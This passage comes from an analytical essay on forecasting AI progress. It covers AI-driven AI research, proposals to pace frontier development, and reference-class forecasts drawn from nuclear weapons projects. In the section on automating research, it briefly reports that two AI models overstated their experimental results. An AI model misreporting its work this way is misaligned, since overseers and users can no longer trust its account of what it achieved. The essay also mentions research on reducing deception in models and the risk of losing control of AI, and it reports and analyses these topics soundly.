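| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson think a value above 1 is plausible, but nobody can yet measure r for research that AI does by itself. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, because with an r of 2 it implies infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years.

The most important objection is that researchers need both ideas and chips to run experiments. If doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips produces only 1.4 times as much research, r has to exceed 2 before progress speeds up. Some experiments also take weeks no matter how many researchers there are.

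Recent tests suggest that AI is still poor at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

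AI does much better when it can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But in *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang's November rerun of the test, found that three newer models did no better than guessing.

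These results are compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Programming and running experiments take up much of a researcher's time, so a company can gain a lot from automating them while people still choose what to study. The work left to people would limit the total gain, as serial steps do.

Any very useful tool could double speed once, so a single doubling also does not prove that there is a feedback loop. Software improvements that kept arriving faster without a matching increase in chips or staff would be stronger evidence.

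### Slowing down on purpose

Several people who run AI companies now want the option of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

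If a company produces a new generation of models every six months, a wait of two to three months would lengthen the interval to eight or nine months at most. The real delay would be shorter, because its researchers could keep working with the older model. The wait would matter more if AI research sped up sharply. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year to build on one another, and a 60-day wait about six, however quickly models could design their successors.

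Such a rule has to define "much stronger". OpenAI's leaders have suggested measuring a model's strength by how well it predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan objects that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

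A national project might make slowing down easier, because one organisation would control the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the project a board with the power to stop it, formal safety checks before each new stage, and limits on how far AI may speed up its own research. But a government that created the project to win a race might be reluctant to use those powers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a US national project as carrying a high risk of war and of losing control of AI. They prefer an international agreement that would let governments halt dangerous development everywhere.

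Without such an agreement, a country that waits may lose its lead. A rival eight months behind that ignored the rule could catch up after three or four waits of 60 to 90 days. Chip controls could let the United States slow down without falling behind, but only as long as they worked. If Moonshot's fears are justified, losing access to overseas chips would add about six months to each of its release cycles, while Amodei's rule would add at most three months to each of an American company's.

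## How should past cases be combined into a forecast, and how far can it be trusted?

Suppose a government commits in January 2027 to building an AI system that can do all the work of a leading AI company's research staff, and asks an adviser how likely the project is to succeed by the end of 2036. The adviser could base a starting estimate on past projects, but it could be anywhere from 3 to 86 per cent depending on which projects the adviser counts. Following a fixed procedure still requires a good deal of judgement, but it lets readers see those judgements and makes it harder to pick cases for the answer they give.

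### A procedure

1. Define the event precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened, and say what starts the clock. In this example the clock starts at the major commitment and stops when an outside evaluator confirms that the system can do the work.
2. Write down the reference classes before looking at how their members turned out.
3. Include the failures, even projects that sponsors quietly abandoned.
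4. Give each class a weight, and write down the similarities that justify it.
5. Combine the classes into a single figure.
6. Change the doubtful choices one at a time and see how far the figure moves.
7. Adjust the result for direct evidence about the new project.

Anyone who already knows the history will find it hard to list the classes without being influenced by how the cases turned out. For example, the outcomes of the 17 nuclear projects may have influenced Hymans's decision to split them at 1970, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an independent reason to choose that date.

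### A worked example

Those 17 projects are a good class to start with because they include failures. Seven of them (41 per cent) produced a bomb within ten years of the decision to build one. Seven of the projects began before 1970, and six of those produced a bomb in that time (86 per cent). Only one of the ten that began later did, South Africa's (10 per cent). The table shows how these figures change when some of the doubtful choices are made differently.

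| Choice | All projects | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed, divided at 1970 | 41% | 86% | 10% |
| India, which took exactly ten years, counted as too late | 35% | 71% | 10% |
| Wartime Germany added as a failure | 39% | 75% | 10% |
| Groups divided at 1960 instead | 41% | 83% | 18% |

The choice of group matters far more than any of these details. Both groups are also so small that, even if the projects were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to almost 100 per cent for the early group, and from under 1 to about 45 per cent for the later one.

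An adviser who thinks both groups are relevant can mix them:

forecast = w × 86% + (1 − w) × 10%

Here w is the weight on the early group. A weight of 25 per cent gives a forecast of 29 per cent, equal weights give 48 per cent, and a weight of 75 per cent gives 67 per cent.

The method of averaging matters less. Sarma and colleagues describe how the forecasting team Samotsvety discards its members' extreme estimates and takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 6 to 1 in favour for the early group and 9 to 1 against for the later one, so the geometric mean is √(6 × 1/9), or 0.82. That is a 45 per cent chance, close to the 48 per cent from a simple average.

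### Which projects does an AI programme resemble?

Like the early group, an American AI project would have a rich sponsor with able scientists and a strong industry, and no treaty forbids the work. If Hymans is right that good management explains much of the early success, the project would also resemble that group in having companies that already run large research teams. A Chinese project would have a little less in common with the early group, because American export controls limit its supply of chips, as later controls limited the supply of nuclear equipment. An adviser might therefore put a 75 per cent weight on the early group for an American project and 50 per cent for a Chinese one, which gives forecasts of 67 and 48 per cent.

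Both forecasts are probably too high, because every government on the list except the American one knew from the start that a bomb would work. Nobody has yet built the AI system in this example, and the American programme is the only case on the list that was also a first attempt. It succeeded, but one success is weak evidence of how often first attempts fail.

The adviser therefore needs a class of ambitious goals that nobody had reached before. He cannot take a success rate from the military programmes and well-known disappointments covered earlier, because they are not a representative sample. Davidson's preferred rate for ambitious technologies, a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, implies about 3 per cent within ten years. That is probably too low for a crash programme, since it describes whole fields of research at their ordinary pace. Averaging it with the 67 per cent from the nuclear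 projects gives an estimate of 35 per cent for the American project.

### Adding direct evidence

The estimate of 35 per cent does not account for what AI systems can already do. The adviser can add this evidence by multiplying the odds by a factor that reflects its strength, the same rule that applied to experts who say AGI is decades away. The table shows the effect of three such factors.

| Starting estimate | Evidence three times likelier before a failure | Three times likelier before a success | Ten times likelier before a success |
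|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25% | 53% |
| 35% | 15% | 62% | 84% |
| 67% | 40% | 86% | 95% |
| 86% | 67% | 95% | 98% |

Nobody can calculate the right factor for AI. AI does a growing share of its developers' programming and experiments, which counts in favour of success, but it has a poor record at inventing new research methods. A factor of three in favour seems defensible and would raise the estimate from 35 to 62 per cent, but another adviser could reasonably choose one or ten.

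An adviser should count each piece of evidence only once. If they gave the early nuclear projects a high weight because AI has been advancing quickly, they should not use that fact again when adjusting the odds.

Sarma and colleagues rate several kinds of direct evidence by how consistent and independent they are. They rate trends in computing power and the amount companies are investing as high, continued gains from training larger models as medium, and predictions of a particular year as low. They also warn that the companies investing most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending and forecasts are not independent evidence.

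### Does forecasting by analogy work?

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a similar method on political and commercial disputes, asking experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. The experts list past situations that resemble the new one, rate how similar each is, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. An administrator then derives the forecast, for instance by taking the outcome matched to the case the expert rated most similar. This makes it harder for experts to fall back on what they already expected.

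| Method | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who knew at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a related test in which participants had to think through the role of each party to a conflict before predicting what would happen. They did little better than guessing, which would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Students of organisational behaviour were right 33 per cent of the time, and naval postgraduate students, who counted as the experts, were right 31 per cent of the time.

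Having several analogies seems to help. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that structured analogies reduced errors by 39 per cent when experts could think of at least two analogies. In an earlier study, simulated interaction, in which people act out the conflict being forecast, reduced errors by 47 per cent.

These results support using a structured procedure rather than an unaided hunch, but they give weaker support for using one to predict when an AI breakthrough will happen. The experts had to choose among a few possible decisions, which is easier than estimating a number of years. Those who reached 60 per cent also had relevant experience, which may account for part of the gain, and nobody has direct experience of a project that built human-level AI. Even with the procedure, experts as a whole were wrong more often than right.

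### How leaders choose their analogies

Political leaders seldom follow a procedure like this. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) studied how American officials used history when they decided to go to war in Vietnam in 1965. In *Analogies at War*, he argues that leaders use analogies to work out what to do, as well as to justify decisions they have already made. Officials could find a precedent for either choice. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and Korea, where the United States fought from 1950, seemed to favour intervention, while Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, was a warning against it.

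Khong found that decision-makers pick analogies on the basis of "superficial similarities" (quoted in Hornstein 2021, *Afghanistanization*). Hornstein applies this idea to the Obama administration, which often compared the war in Afghanistan with Vietnam, and argues that officials take surface similarities as proof that an analogy is sound. Hornstein thinks officials probably also relied on whatever came to mind most easily.

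Both habits favour the atomic bomb as a comparison for AI. It is famous, and like AI it involved brilliant scientists, huge sums and fear of a rival. But some of these similarities are of little use in predicting speed. A forecast of duration depends more on whether the work has long steps that must be done one after another, and whether anyone knows the goal is achievable. These features are much less visible. Forecasters who write down the similarities behind each weight have to notice which kind they are relying on.

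### What two recent reviews found

Researchers have used the nuclear comparison far more to propose policies than to predict dates. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The works consistently note that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, it advances very quickly, and there is no consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

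Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, because three of its main uses do not depend on close similarity. It provides concepts such as deterrence. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finally, the comparison makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

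This is a reasonable defence of the analogy, but it doesn't extend to forecasting. A failed treaty can be a useful warning even if AI has little in common with uranium, but a forecast that AI will take as long as the bomb did depends on the two being alike in whatever determines speed. Hatz's selection of works may also make the analogy look more useful than it is. The review left out works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or didn't make recommendations for AI, so writers who dismissed the analogy briefly were less likely to be included.

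The review by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, covers methods of forecasting AGI. The estimates it collected differ by more than a decade:

| Method | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Samotsvety's forecasters, January 2023 | about 2043 |
| Comparison with the computing power of brains, updated in 2022 | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's model of computing trends, as of March 2026 | about 2033 |
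| Forecasters on the website Metaculus, early 2026 | about 2033 |

These methods define the target differently, and Metaculus's definition is easier to meet than most. Nearly all the estimates have moved earlier over the past few years. Sarma and colleagues regard this shift as a meaningful signal, though they put little trust in any particular year. The signal is weaker than it looks if the forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new models.

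Experts have also long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The 2023 survey fits this pattern, since 2047 was then 24 years away, but the two estimates of 2033 do not. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

Their review is a broad overview, not a systematic search like Hatz's. Language models wrote most of the text, and researchers directed them and checked the claims and references. The researchers found no sign that the models' errors had biased the analysis in one direction, but they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots.

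### The dispute over the outside view

Few people object to forecasting from the statistics of similar cases when there are many of them. People disagree about whether the method is still reliable when the cases are few and unlike the new one.

Its defenders can point to experiments in which people predicted less accurately when they thought in more detail. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group to describe exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping. That group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, on average.

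Experts on nuclear weapons can make the same mistake. Hymans quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised country with enough determination could build a bomb in under three years. None of the 17 projects was that fast. Reed and Stillman could still be right about countries such as Germany, which has not tried since the war, but the record is a good reason to doubt them.

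Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, objects to the term "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo argues that it once meant reference class forecasting but now also covers many other things, such as extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that only about a fifth of its uses involve a reference class. The rest get credibility from studies that tested something else. Kokotajlo also lists examples of what people call the outside view and what they call the inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists.

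Kokotajlo also rejects the claim that forecasters must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen it arrive. The method works best when there have been many similar events, so a lack of precedent counts against using it. Kokotajlo still recommends reference classes, and mentions Davidson's as a proper use of the idea, but wants people to name the method they are using. Readers can then ask why a forecaster chose wartime weapons projects, for example, as the reference class, a question the forecaster may avoid by saying only "on the outside view".

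A related complaint is that forecasters can choose whichever class gives the answer they want. The nuclear projects would make this easy, because a forecaster could cite the 86 per cent to alarm the public or the 10 per cent to reassure it, and both figures accurately describe the same history.

Defenders of the term reply that most people still pay too little attention to past cases, and that people who drop a poor comparison may rely instead on a worse guess from the details. They prefer to say "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", to remind people that there are always several. Kokotajlo's remedy is more demanding and probably better, because forecasters must then say what their evidence is. By that standard, most comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb are analogies. The bomb projects resemble one another far more than any of them resembles AI, so a base rate calculated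 from them is less reliable for AI than it would be for another bomb.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about a technology can affect how hard people work on it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry built its plans around the trend, and Gordon Moore, who first described it, later said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

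When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, two different forecasts can be equally correct. Suppose a project has a 30 per cent chance of success on its present budget and a 50 per cent chance on a doubled one, and the government will double the budget only if its adviser puts the chance at 50 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would be correct because the government would double the budget, and a forecast of 30 per cent would be correct because the budget would stay the same. Data on past projects therefore cannot settle which figure to publish.

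Beliefs about rivals have the same effect. Fear of a German bomb made an early American one more likely, even though Germany had cut back its programme before the American project received top priority. Comparing AI with the Manhattan Project could have a similar effect. If American officials wrongly believe that China is running a Manhattan Project for AI, they may start one, and China may respond by starting its own. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about companies, which may spend heavily because they fear losing to a competitor, whether or not they think powerful AI is close.

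A race could also change how carefully people work. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In this model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

Two proposals could limit the problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which say how the chances would change under different policies. The adviser in the example would report both figures, 30 per cent on the present budget and 50 per cent on a doubled one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any American AGI project include a group to track rivals' progress, and that its leaders stay open to the possibility that racing will not make the country safer. Such a group would help only if the leaders were willing to slow down when they learned that their rival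 was behind. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany fell behind, or even when Germany surrendered.
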